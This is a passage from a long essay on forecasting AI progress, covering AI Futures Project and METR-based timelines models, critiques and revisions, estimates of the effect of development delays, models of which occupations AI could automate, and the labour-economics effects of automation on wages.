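- how fast AI's judgement improves as effective compute rises
- how fast new ideas become harder to find

With Lifland's median values, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before, so better judgement can't sustain an explosion by itself. In 38% of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Progress can be fast even in the other 62%, because the company keeps adding chips.

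AI Futures Project describes many of the model's inputs as intuitive guesses, and its forecasters also adjust the output by judgement. Eli Lifland's version gave a median date of late 2030 for an automated coder. Lifland moved this to 2032 to allow for unknown flaws in the model and possible data shortages, and left a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was late 2029. In 43% of Lifland's simulations, superintelligence followed the automated coder within three years. Lifland raised this probability to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

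### A small change in the doubling time

In most of these simulations, each doubling of the time horizon takes less effective compute than the last. The group reasons that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length, so horizons must at some point rise sharply. But METR's data don't show how quickly the compute needed for each doubling falls, or whether it falls at all.

Suppose AI has a horizon of one hour, the first doubling takes five months, and an automated coder needs a horizon of 4,096 hours, or about two years of full-time work. That is twelve doublings away:

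| Length of each doubling compared with the last | Months to an 8-hour horizon | Months to a 4,096-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 13.6 | 36 |
| The same | 15 | 60 |
| 10% longer | 16.6 | 107 |

The fastest and slowest paths are three months apart after three doublings but finish almost six years apart. METR's estimates are too rough to detect a three-month difference, since the confidence interval for a single model can span a year of progress.

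Thomas Kwa, who worked on METR's time horizons, found that changing the equivalent input in the AI Futures Model could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa argues in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* that time horizons are too poorly defined to determine this input, and that direct measures of how much AI helps researchers would narrow the range. In a similar check on his own version, Kokotajlo made every doubling equally long and changed nothing else, which delayed the automated coder by five years to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of recent years, the date moved back to 2030.

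### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa's alternative, from February 2026, has 8 parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33. It leaves out time horizons and treats coding and research judgement as one kind of work. Two equations describe it:

dS/dt = (L/(1−f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E/(C·S))^v)

S is software efficiency, C is compute, L is human labour and f is the share of research tasks AI can do. The first equation is Jones's law with compute added. As AI takes over tasks, people concentrate on the rest, so at 50% automation each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, and at 99% it gets a hundred times as much. The exponents α and ζ determine how much labour and compute contribute. In the second equation, f rises along an S-curve as effective compute, C·S, grows. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v determines how steep the curve is.

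| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Software progress in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25–50% |
| Growth in effective compute that takes automation from 50% to 73% | 4.5-fold to 67-fold |
| Difficulty parameter β | 0.3–1 |
| α + ζ | 0.8–1 |
| Labour's part of that total | 12–35% |
| Human labour | Doubles each year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
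| Compute | 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then gradually slower |

Kwa drew the uncertain values at random from these ranges. In the median simulation, AI can do 99% of AI research tasks in 2032.

Most of this result comes from extending current growth. Effective compute initially grows 13-fold a year, from 5-fold gains in software and 2.6-fold gains in compute. With v in the middle of its range, this multiplies the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks by about 2.5 a year. That ratio has to rise from 0.6, the middle of Kwa's starting range, to 99. At a constant pace, this would take 5.7 years, until September 2031. Feedback from automation contributes less because labour has a small weight. With mid-range parameter values, a hundredfold increase in labour per task makes software progress only 2.6 times as fast.

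The steepness of the S-curve, v, matters much more. In the same calculation, the wait varies from 3 to 8.4 years across Kwa's range for v. Nobody has measured v directly. Kwa suggests estimating it from repeated trials of how much AI helps researchers, or from the number of tasks that companies automate each year.

To be cautious, Kwa assumed that AI never automates everything, that automated tasks can't make up for the ones people still do, and that superhuman research judgement brings no extra benefit. These assumptions rule out faster-than-exponential growth unless the inputs themselves grow that fast, so the model can't be used to determine whether an explosion will follow automation. Even without an explosion, most simulations have 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. Kwa was less cautious in assuming that extra compute can make up for scarce labour without limit, which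 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 1.

Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. In Kwa's model, later dates require both slow automation and steeply rising difficulty. Its rough agreement with the AI Futures Model is weaker support than it seems, because Kwa based the inputs partly on other forecasting models and wrote up the work in about 15 hours.

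### Three revisions in one year

AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in April, August and November 2026. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites new METR data as a major reason. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long time horizons currently take to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, after Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. This lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at a four-month doubling time.

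By August the group had become less willing to rely on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. For the simplest version, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. The same calculation would give spring 2029 if uplift were really 1.2, as one of METR's trials suggested, or autumn 2027 if it were 4, as Anthropic's staff reported.

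The group also extrapolated AI companies' revenue and got dates similar to those from uplift and time horizons. Kokotajlo took this agreement as a reason for more confidence. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and AI Futures Project acknowledged that they might have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. The August version also accounted for retraining time, which made very fast intelligence explosions less likely.

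The November revision was the largest. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them in August, had given this a 50% chance before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculated that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. They looked for the fault in the model but reached no firm conclusion, and used several other methods to produce a new date:

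| Method | When AI matches the best AI researchers |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research work that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rising benefit of each point on Epoch AI's capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

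These methods share much of their evidence, a lot of which comes from Anthropic. The last one is especially fragile because it discards almost all the simulations and keeps those with the most aggressive inputs. METR would not have been surprised if the pace had risen only 1.3-fold. If AI were responsible for 80% of that increase, its effect would be about 1.2-fold, and a very different set of simulations would match. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to have a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later.

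### Running a model backwards

Modellers usually test a forecasting model with a backtest, in which they start it at an earlier date, give it only the information people had then, and compare the result with what happened. Kwa wanted to backtest the model but thought it probably wasn't feasible, because the main effect in the model is AI's contribution to AI research, and there was hardly any before 2025.

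A backtest may expose a model's faults even if it can't confirm the model. In 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, ran part of the model behind the dates in *AI 2027* backwards. It implied that AI progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, but one of the model's forecasters had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

titotal's other main objection concerned shrinking doublings. In one version of the model, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time. Infinitely many such doublings fit into 45 months, whatever the starting point. A reader replaced the starting horizon of 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter, and the median date for superhuman coding was still 2035. The forecasters had initially treated the 10% as certain, although the result depends heavily on it. titotal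 also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data almost equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months.

Later data have not clearly shown whether the doubling time is constant or shrinking. Between March 2025 and November 2026, the longest measured horizon rose from about 1 hour to 27 hours, or 4.8 doublings. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, a constant doubling time would have produced 4.4 doublings over that period, and 5.6 if each doubling took 10% less time than the last. The comparison is rough, because METR changed its tasks and the *AI 2027* model used horizons at 80% reliability, not 50%.

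AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defends imperfect models much as AI Impacts does, by arguing that people already rely on some forecast of AGI when they make decisions such as whether to spend years at law school. This is a good defence of making an explicit forecast, but it doesn't answer the objection that the particular curve had little support.

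With Lifland's median inputs, the December 2025 model moved the forecast for superhuman coding from January 2027 to December 2031. AI Futures Project attributes about two years of the shift to a smaller benefit from early automation, the part of the model that titotal had run backwards. The old version had left out diminishing returns to software research and contained a bug that exaggerated AI's contribution in the years before full automation. The other three years came in roughly equal parts from new estimates of time horizons, slower projected growth in chips and staff, and the inclusion of experimental compute. Within a year of these improvements, new evidence had moved the forecast most of the way back to 2027.

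### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* also contained predictions that people could check as events unfolded. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland said the team had accepted a less plausible scenario in order to make it more detailed, because a specific story is useful even when it is unlikely. The scenario's dates roughly matched Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's quantitative predictions with what happened and found that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. The figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging over categories gave 58% to 66%, while counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In August, with more data, the group raised its overall estimate to between 70% and 90%.

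The scenario correctly placed coding automation in early 2026. It predicted that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind the leading American company, and they were about seven months behind. But American companies had not reached the predicted level of security, and as far as the group knew, the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects as predicted. The scenario also greatly overestimated how much the public would care about AI, at least according to the survey the group had chosen as a measure.

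In August, AI's effect on the speed of research was one of the measures furthest behind schedule, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of that effect at the start of the scenario. In November, based on METR's report, the group put the same measure five months ahead of schedule. AI's contribution may have risen quickly, but a swing that large also shows how poorly anyone had been measuring it. Naam uses another measure and concludes that progress is behind schedule. At 80% reliability, the task lengths in the scenario were more than 110 times those that OpenAI and Google reported from their own work.

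Most of the grading was self-assessment, though the individual scores are published. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions more broadly, and it supports the graders' view that the scenario was closer to events than most forecasts. The general public and forecasters with strong records in geopolitics underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Anyone who habitually predicts rapid progress will look accurate over 18 months of rapid progress, so this doesn't show that the same people will be right about what happens after full automation.

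Future grading will be harder because, since August, AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if companies went as fast as technology allowed. If companies deliberately slow down and a milestone comes late, nobody can say for certain whether the forecast was wrong.

### Forecasts of slower progress

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who helped produce several of the estimates of returns to research effort, expects full automation much later. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put that chance above 50%.

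Erdil mainly doubts that there will be a software explosion. It would require AI to keep finding much more efficient ways to use the same chips and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data, and the feedback would have to last through many orders of magnitude of improvement. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in that. Kokotajlo replied that AI research will probably be fully automated in 2027, and that today's weaknesses, such as AI's need for enormous amounts of data, would then disappear fairly quickly. They therefore disagree mostly about what happens after automation, for which there are no data.

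What happens by 2029 won't clearly settle the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Erdil about an intelligence explosion. An explosion by then is at least 2.5 times as likely under Kokotajlo's forecast as under Erdil's, and no explosion is at least 1.6 times as likely under Erdil's as under Kokotajlo's. Their predictions for 2027 are further apart. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed.

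*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) accepts much of METR's evidence but not the November forecast. METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its findings are not evidence about whether companies can collect the data AI may need to beat experts in other fields. The AI Futures Model treats that step as one more research milestone. Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic's growing supply of experimental compute caused part of the acceleration. If AI accounted for half the doubling in pace instead of 80%, it would have raised the pace 1.4-fold, not 1.7-fold.

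The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the revision but not its size. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he put the chance of AI matching the best AI researchers in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He warned that small differences in how fast an exponential speeds up can greatly shift the dates of events, and that people should plan for both early and late dates.

### Estimating the effect of a delay

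Forecasting models can also compare policies. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to the company's next pretraining run, the long initial training that creates a new model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The next day, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

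The estimate is so low because staff and existing AI models keep finding better methods during the six weeks. The delayed run uses those methods, so the company recovers most of the lost time. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the effect.

Amodei also proposed a waiting period before a company may use each new frontier model for AI research, and committed Anthropic to 14 days as an experiment. This interrupts the feedback loop directly, and the delays add up over successive models:

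| Waiting period | AI matches the best AI researchers | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days later |
| 60–90 days | 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later | – |

Gould and Bostock (2026) produced the figures for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* by running the group's latest model themselves. They explain that researchers lose little during each wait because they can still use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The other figures are Lifland's medians. For the 60–90-day period, Lifland generously assumed that the rule started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model.

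A comparison like this can be more reliable than the dates the model predicts. If the model puts every milestone two years too early, the error appears in the runs with and without the delay, and much of it cancels out. But an error in how the model represents training would not cancel out. If companies need a new pretraining run to benefit from most of their discoveries, a six-week delay would set them back far more than three days.

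## Forecasting which work AI could do

Forecasting when AI could do the work of a bookkeeper or a nurse requires a model that lists what people do in each job and estimates when AI could do it well and cheaply enough. A forecast that AI will match the best AI researchers in 2027 doesn't include those estimates. Since the early 2000s, economists have sorted work by how easily machines could do it, but most of their theories don't include when machines could do it.

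### Safe and unsafe tasks

The economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane divided tasks into routine and non-routine ones. A task is routine if a programmer can write down rules for it, as with adding up a payroll. People do non-routine tasks without being able to state the rules. In 2003 the economists gave driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque as examples of non-routine work. In 2013, Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* reported that engineers understood both problems well enough to automate many related tasks. Machine learning accounted for much of this progress, because a program that learns from examples does not need a programmer to write the rules.

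Frey and Osborne argued that, with enough data, computers could already do almost any task that didn't require one of three abilities: perceiving and handling objects in cluttered surroundings, creative intelligence, and social intelligence, such as persuading or caring for people. They called these "bottlenecks" and thought computers were unlikely to replace people in such work within the next decade or two.

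Frey and Osborne's best-known estimate, that 47% of American workers had jobs at high risk of automation, was based on judgements about 70 occupations. Machine learning researchers at a workshop in Oxford labelled each one as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then fitted a statistical model linking these labels to nine attributes of the occupations, such as the manual dexterity and originality they required, and used it to give the other 632 occupations a probability of automation. They counted a probability above 70% as high risk. The 47% is an estimate of what might become technically possible, perhaps within a decade or two, and is not a forecast of job losses.

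Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) objected in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* that people with the same job title do different tasks. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, yet only 24% of these clerks worked without any group work or face-to-face contact. They gave shop sales staff a 92% probability, though only 4% worked without such interaction. Arntz and colleagues used a survey in which individual workers described their tasks, estimated how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, and calculated a new probability for each worker. They estimated that only 9% of American workers were at high risk of automation.

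Arntz and colleagues accepted the Oxford judgements about what machines can do, so the drop from 47% to 9% does not reflect a disagreement about that. Most of the original probabilities were very high or very low. The new ones lie closer to the middle, so far fewer pass 70%. Part of the change probably comes from the method, since predictions from a regression usually vary less than the data behind them. A worker with a 60% probability is not counted, although by the same estimate the job is more likely than not to be automatable.

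### Exposure scores for language models

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) rated tasks by their exposure to language models in particular, using a US government database of 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations. A task counts as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, would at least halve the time a person needs without lowering the quality. Human reviewers and GPT-4 both applied this test. By this test, about 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half exposed.

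Exposure covers tools that help a worker as well as tools that replace one, and Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when employers would adopt either. The results also depend on how much extra software we assume. Based on the human reviewers' ratings, 3% of workers had more than half their tasks exposed to a language model alone, and up to 49% did when additional software and other kinds of generative AI were included.

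*AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) documents that many researchers still use the 2023 scores. It cites an experiment in which three newer models applied the same test to the same kind of data, and average exposure differed 3.6-fold. The models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work. Some of the difference may come from real progress in AI, but a government can hardly use a score to decide which workers need help if the score depends so much on who does the rating. The paper also cites a comparison of a decade of exposure measures, which found that they correlate weakly, and sometimes negatively, with one another.

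Some newer measures change over time. Lund and colleagues describe an index by Dominski and Lee that rates occupations at five stages of AI capability, from narrow machine learning to agents. The index can show how exposure spreads from one stage to the next, but forecasters still have to predict when each stage will arrive.

### Which barriers have fallen

The need for creative and social skills, which Frey and Osborne considered bottlenecks to automation, no longer keeps AI from doing much written work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge AI's answers to tasks from their own occupations. Reviewers considered 57% of answers good enough to use unedited in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media, 62% in community and social service, and 64% in office and administrative work, which Frey and Osborne had put mostly in the high-risk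 group. The test did not cover the in-person parts of social work.

Frey and Osborne's prediction about perception and manipulation has held up better. Ege Erdil's list of what AI might do in 2027 included controlling robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed, which suggests that AI could not yet do so in 2026. Frey and Osborne were also right that algorithms might soon be able to do much of the work of software engineers, an occupation that many people considered safe.

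In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues found that jobs relying heavily on science and critical thinking were less exposed than others, while those relying on programming were more exposed. By January 2025, AI could score 75% on a PhD-level science test. In data from Mertens and colleagues, the figures for written tasks were almost the same in science (55%) and computing (56%).

In 2015 Brundage reviewed the division between routine and non-routine work, the three bottlenecks and several other theories, including Autor's view that new tasks are safer than old ones and David Deming's finding that social skills had protected jobs. He noticed that they all described the state of the art at one date. None accounted for faster hardware or the difficulty of combining several abilities in one system, so they couldn't be used to predict which barrier AI would overcome next.

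### What a model of work has to add

A model of AI research needs to cover only what AI can do. Brundage wanted a model of work to include demand too, meaning what quality customers will accept from a machine and at what price. A tourist may accept a rough translation of a menu but not of a lease. Customers may come to prefer a machine if it is much faster or more reliable than any person. Researchers would need surveys or experiments with consumers to find out what quality and price they will accept.

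Rare but catastrophic failures, and the expert effort needed to adapt a system to each workplace, can keep AI that scores well on tests from being useful in practice. These obstacles matter even more when an employer is paying. Brundage added three others.

Whether robots replace people in physical work depends partly on how much the robots cost compared with local wages. Frey and Osborne reported that industrial robots with machine vision typically cost $100,000 to $150,000, and that the industry expected the price to fall to $50,000 to $75,000 within a decade. Spread over five years, the midpoints of these ranges are $25,000 and $12,500 a year. If maintenance is free and each robot replaces one person, a factory that pays workers $15,000 a year would buy robots only at the lower price, while one that pays $40,000 would buy them at either price.

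Some jobs have much more training data than others. Google could measure and improve its translation software because the United Nations had already paid people to translate its documents into six languages. Much less data exists for occupations whose members leave few written records.

Jobs also combine different services. A waiter carries food and chats with the guests, so a robot that carries food does only part of the job. But employers can sometimes change the work to suit the machine, which can make a task automatable without any progress in AI. Brundage's list omits this possibility. In Frey and Osborne's examples, builders assemble parts of houses in factories, where conditions hardly vary, and the robot maker Kiva stuck bar codes on warehouse floors so that its robots did not have to recognise their surroundings.

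### Building the model

A simple forecast for one job has six steps:

1. List the tasks and note which ones depend on others.
2. Rate how hard each task is for AI, for example by its current success rate.
3. Apply a trend to the success rates.
4. Decide how reliable the whole job has to be.
5. Compare the cost of using AI with the cost of employing a person.
6. Add a delay for adoption.

Take a clerk who handles insurance claims in ten linked tasks, from opening the file to authorising the payment. A mistake in any of them spoils the claim. Suppose AI succeeds at each task 95% of the time and its failures are independent. It then handles 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of claims correctly. If the failure rate on each task halves every two years, the results are:

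| Years from now | Success on each task | Success on the whole claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 60% |
| 2 | 97.5% | 78% |
| 4 | 98.75% | 88% |
| 6 | 99.4% | 94% |
| 8 | 99.7% | 97% |

An insurer that needs 80% of claims handled correctly waits less than two and a half years, and one that needs 95% waits more than six and a half. Checking can shorten the wait. If a reviewer catches and corrects four-fifths of the mistakes after each task, the success rate per task rises from 95% to 99%, and the system can already handle 90% of claims correctly.

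The fifth step can replace a guess about acceptable reliability with a calculation. In Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, a company gives a task to AI when the full cost, including the cost of risks, is lower than for a person. The cost of developing the AI system counts too, divided by the number of times the company uses it. For the insurer:

cost per claim = set-up cost / number of claims + running cost + failure rate × cost of a failure

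Suppose the clerk costs $20 a claim, mistakes included. The AI system costs $200,000 to set up and $1 a claim to run, and it gets 40% of claims wrong, each of which takes $30 of staff time to find and redo. A company with 100,000 claims would pay $2 + $1 + 0.4 × $30, or $15 a claim, so AI would already save it money despite the errors. A company with 10,000 claims would pay $33 a claim and is better off with the clerk. The price of running AI has been falling very fast, but it makes up only $1 of either total, so further cuts would hardly affect the decision.

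If a failed claim costs $300, perhaps because nobody notices the error until the customer sues, the larger company would pay $123 a claim today. AI becomes cheaper than the clerk only when it handles more than 94% of claims correctly, a little over six years from now. The last step adds the delay from existing contracts, training and regulation. If half of insurers switch within four years of the date when switching would save them money, the typical clerk's employer switches about ten years from now.

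This arithmetic uses invented numbers for one job. Banerjee and colleagues derive conditions for choosing AI but do not estimate costs at real companies. They also leave out how the economy would respond. They treat exposure, adoption, task reassignment and changes in employment as separate stages.

*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) applies a similar approach to 236 American occupations. It multiplies each task's weight by AI's capability at the task, by the chance that AI can do it without handing over to a person, and by an S-shaped adoption curve for the region, then adds up the results to score the occupation. It forecasts that by 2030, 93% of the occupations in the San Francisco Bay Area will score above 0.35, the threshold for moderate risk.

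That percentage depends heavily on Gupta and Kumar's modeling choices. They set the inputs from benchmarks, industry surveys and keyword rules instead of estimating them from changes in jobs. The occupations they highlight for high scores, including credit analysts and judges, reach only 0.43 to 0.47, so a threshold of 0.5 would class even these as low risk. Only the adoption curve changes over time, while AI's capability stays fixed, as in the older theories. The formula also adds tasks together, so ten linked tasks at 95% each score 95% before adoption is factored in, although multiplying them would give about 60%.

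### Crashing waves and rising tides

The third step requires a trend for ordinary work, but most measurements of AI progress come from software work. Mertens and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are collecting the broadest data so far. They ask whether AI progress resembles a crashing wave, where AI goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a certain length, or a rising tide, where AI improves at short and long tasks together.

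The researchers started with 18,786 tasks from the same government database that Eloundou and colleagues used. GPT-4 picked out 11,768 on which a language model might save workers at least 10% of their time. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and with all the information needed to complete it. Forty-one models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, wrote answers of up to 700 words.

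People with at least six months' experience in the occupation each judged five models' answers to an example, without being told that AI had written them. Scores ran from 1, for an answer that someone would have to redo from scratch, to 9, for superior work. A 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer unedited as minimally sufficient. By July 2026, Mertens and colleagues had 60,845 usable ratings of answers to 12,078 examples, covering 6,648 tasks. By the raters' estimates, half the examples would take a person under 2.75 hours, and a tenth would take 25 hours or more.

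Overall, 60% of answers scored at least 7, and the share fell only slowly as tasks got longer. Mertens and colleagues compared their curve with the much steeper one in METR's data. If AI succeeds at 60% of one-hour tasks in both cases, the two slopes imply:

| Length of task | Success with the slope in Mertens and colleagues' data | Success with the slope in METR's data |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 66% | 82% |
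| 1 hour | 60% | 60% |
| 10 hours | 53% | 34% |
| 100 hours | 47% | 15% |

Newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks, which is consistent with a rising tide. Success rates fell clearly with task length in engineering, computing and management, but not in health care or repair work. Legal tasks had the lowest average success rate, at 50%.

Among the best models of each period, the failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years, depending on the length of the task. If this continues, by 2030 AI will succeed at most of these tasks 88–97% of the time, or 85–96% of the time at the quality of an average worker. Mertens and colleagues regard the projection as an upper bound, because growth in computing power may slow. But the newest models they tested date from August 2025, and METR's time horizons have grown faster since then, so progress could also exceed the projection.

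The same data imply that the length of task AI can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, faster than METR's latest figure of 3.6 months. In these data, success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer, so a small rise in success greatly extends the length of task AI can do. If success rates fell as steeply as in METR's data, the same improvement would double the length only about every ten months. The faster doubling therefore does not mean that AI is improving faster at ordinary work than at software, and Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates for this reason.

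### How far the flat curve can be trusted

Differences in the tasks may explain much of the gap between the two curves. METR uses mostly software problems whose answers a program can check, while Mertens and colleagues include many kinds of written work with no single right answer. They found that removing the shortest tasks from METR's data barely changes the slope of its curve, so those tasks don't explain the gap. Errors in the estimated task lengths could flatten their own curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole gap.

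Errors in the ratings could also flatten the relationship between task length and success rate. If reviewers sometimes pass bad answers and fail good ones, success rates at every length move closer together. Such mistakes could easily happen with long tasks. The average computing task in the study would take a person 20 hours, but answers were limited to 700 words. A reviewer can't run a program or follow up a recommendation, and may accept a convincing summary of work that AI hasn't done.

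The examples also leave out searching for information, working with files and dealing with other people over several days. Lund and colleagues describe a harder test, the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents complete projects from real remote work. When the index came out in 2025, the best agents finished 2.5% of the projects acceptably. AI has improved a great deal since then, but both tests covered models from roughly the same period, so the gap between 60% and 2.5% shows how much the definition of a task matters.

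Reliability is another obstacle. Even the best models in the study reached 80% success only on tasks of about five minutes or less. If a job consists of ten linked tasks and AI succeeds at each 88–97% of the time, as projected for 2030, it would complete the whole job without help 28–74% of the time. An employer would still need people to check the work or fix the failures.

If the rising tide is real, workers should get more warning than METR's curve suggests, because AI will do their tasks passably for years before it does them reliably. But moving to longer or more difficult written work will protect them less, since AI is improving at that too.

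### Testing forecasts about work

In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Yong Suk Lee (2026) of the University of Notre Dame argues that machine learning researchers should treat predicting AI's effect on labour as a core problem of their field. Lee wants forecasters to distinguish between predictions of which tasks AI can do, which tasks it actually does at work, how companies reorganise, and what happens to pay and employment. A forecast can be right about which tasks AI can do and still be wrong about the other three.

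Data from early adopters can mislead forecasters. Companies tend to use AI first where they expect the largest gains, so their results probably overstate what others would get. A shortage of workers can also lead a company to adopt AI, and a forecaster may then mistake the shortage for an effect of adoption. Lee suggests combining economists' methods for separating cause and effect with machine learning methods that update forecasts as conditions change. Forecasters could also simulate workers with language models. One group simulated the decisions of 8.4 million New Yorkers about whether to work and checked the totals against official statistics. Lee warns that such simulated people may behave more like the underlying model than like the population.

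Lee's most practical proposal is a public competition in which labour specialists choose the outcomes and teams submit probabilities. The organisers could use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. Suppose one team gives a 90% chance that clerical employment will fall by a certain date, and another gives 60%. The first team scores better if employment falls (0.01 against 0.16) but much worse if it does not (0.81 against 0.36).

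Some economists would say that markets can adjust without such forecasts. Like AI Futures Project, Lee replies that people already rely on forecasts, often poor ones. But Lee acknowledges that machine learning methods also learn from past data and may fail when tasks change.

Forecasts of AI capability and adoption can be checked sooner than forecasts of employment, which take years to score against figures that statistical agencies later revise. For example, Mertens and colleagues' projection for 2030 implies a success rate for each year until then, and they could check those rates by giving the same tasks to new models.

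## From automated tasks to wages and unemployment

Suppose AI takes over 30% of the work of an insurer's 100 claims clerks. The insurer then needs 70 clerks to handle the same number of claims. If lower costs let it cut premiums and sell 20% more policies, it needs 84. Checking AI's decisions and handling appeals might employ another ten, for a total of 94. The other six would have to find work elsewhere, perhaps at businesses where customers spend what they save on insurance. These numbers are invented, but a forecast of job losses needs an estimate of each of these effects, as well as of the share of tasks that AI can do.

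### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built the standard model of these effects in papers from 2018 onwards. In their model, output comes from a long list of tasks, and companies give each task to people or to machines, whichever costs less. Automation changes the demand for labour in three ways:

- Displacement: machines take over tasks, and workers lose the pay for them.
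- Productivity: lower costs raise output, and with it the demand for tasks that people still do.
- New tasks: technology creates work that did not exist before, such as web development.

The pay that workers lose to displacement does not depend on how much money automation saves. If a machine does a $20 task for $19, a worker loses $20 and the economy gains only $1. If the machine does it for $5, the worker loses the same $20, but customers have $15 to spend on other things, many of which people produce. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the first case "so-so automation". Mediocre AI could therefore be worse for workers than excellent AI that takes over the same tasks.

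In the past, new tasks have offset much of the displacement from automation. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones between 1947 and 1987, but amounted to only about half of them between 1987 and 2017. New tasks may not continue to offset displacement. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) argues that people have a limited set of abilities, so machines that had all of them could do the new tasks too.

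Wages also depend on how quickly companies can add machines. In one of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, AI is used for 12% of the economy's tasks by 2030 and makes each of them about 36% cheaper. If investors supplied any amount of capital at the usual return, the average wage would be 5.5% higher than without AI. If capital is scarcer, its owners can charge more for it and keep some of the gain. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for each 1% rise in the price of using it, which reduces the wage gain to 1.9%. By their approximate formula, wages would fall if the capital stock grew by less than about 1.3% for each 1% rise in that price.

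### A worked example

Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which tasks complement each other, so a shortage of one holds back the rest. Machines can do a share b of the tasks, and people have to do the others. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, total output is:

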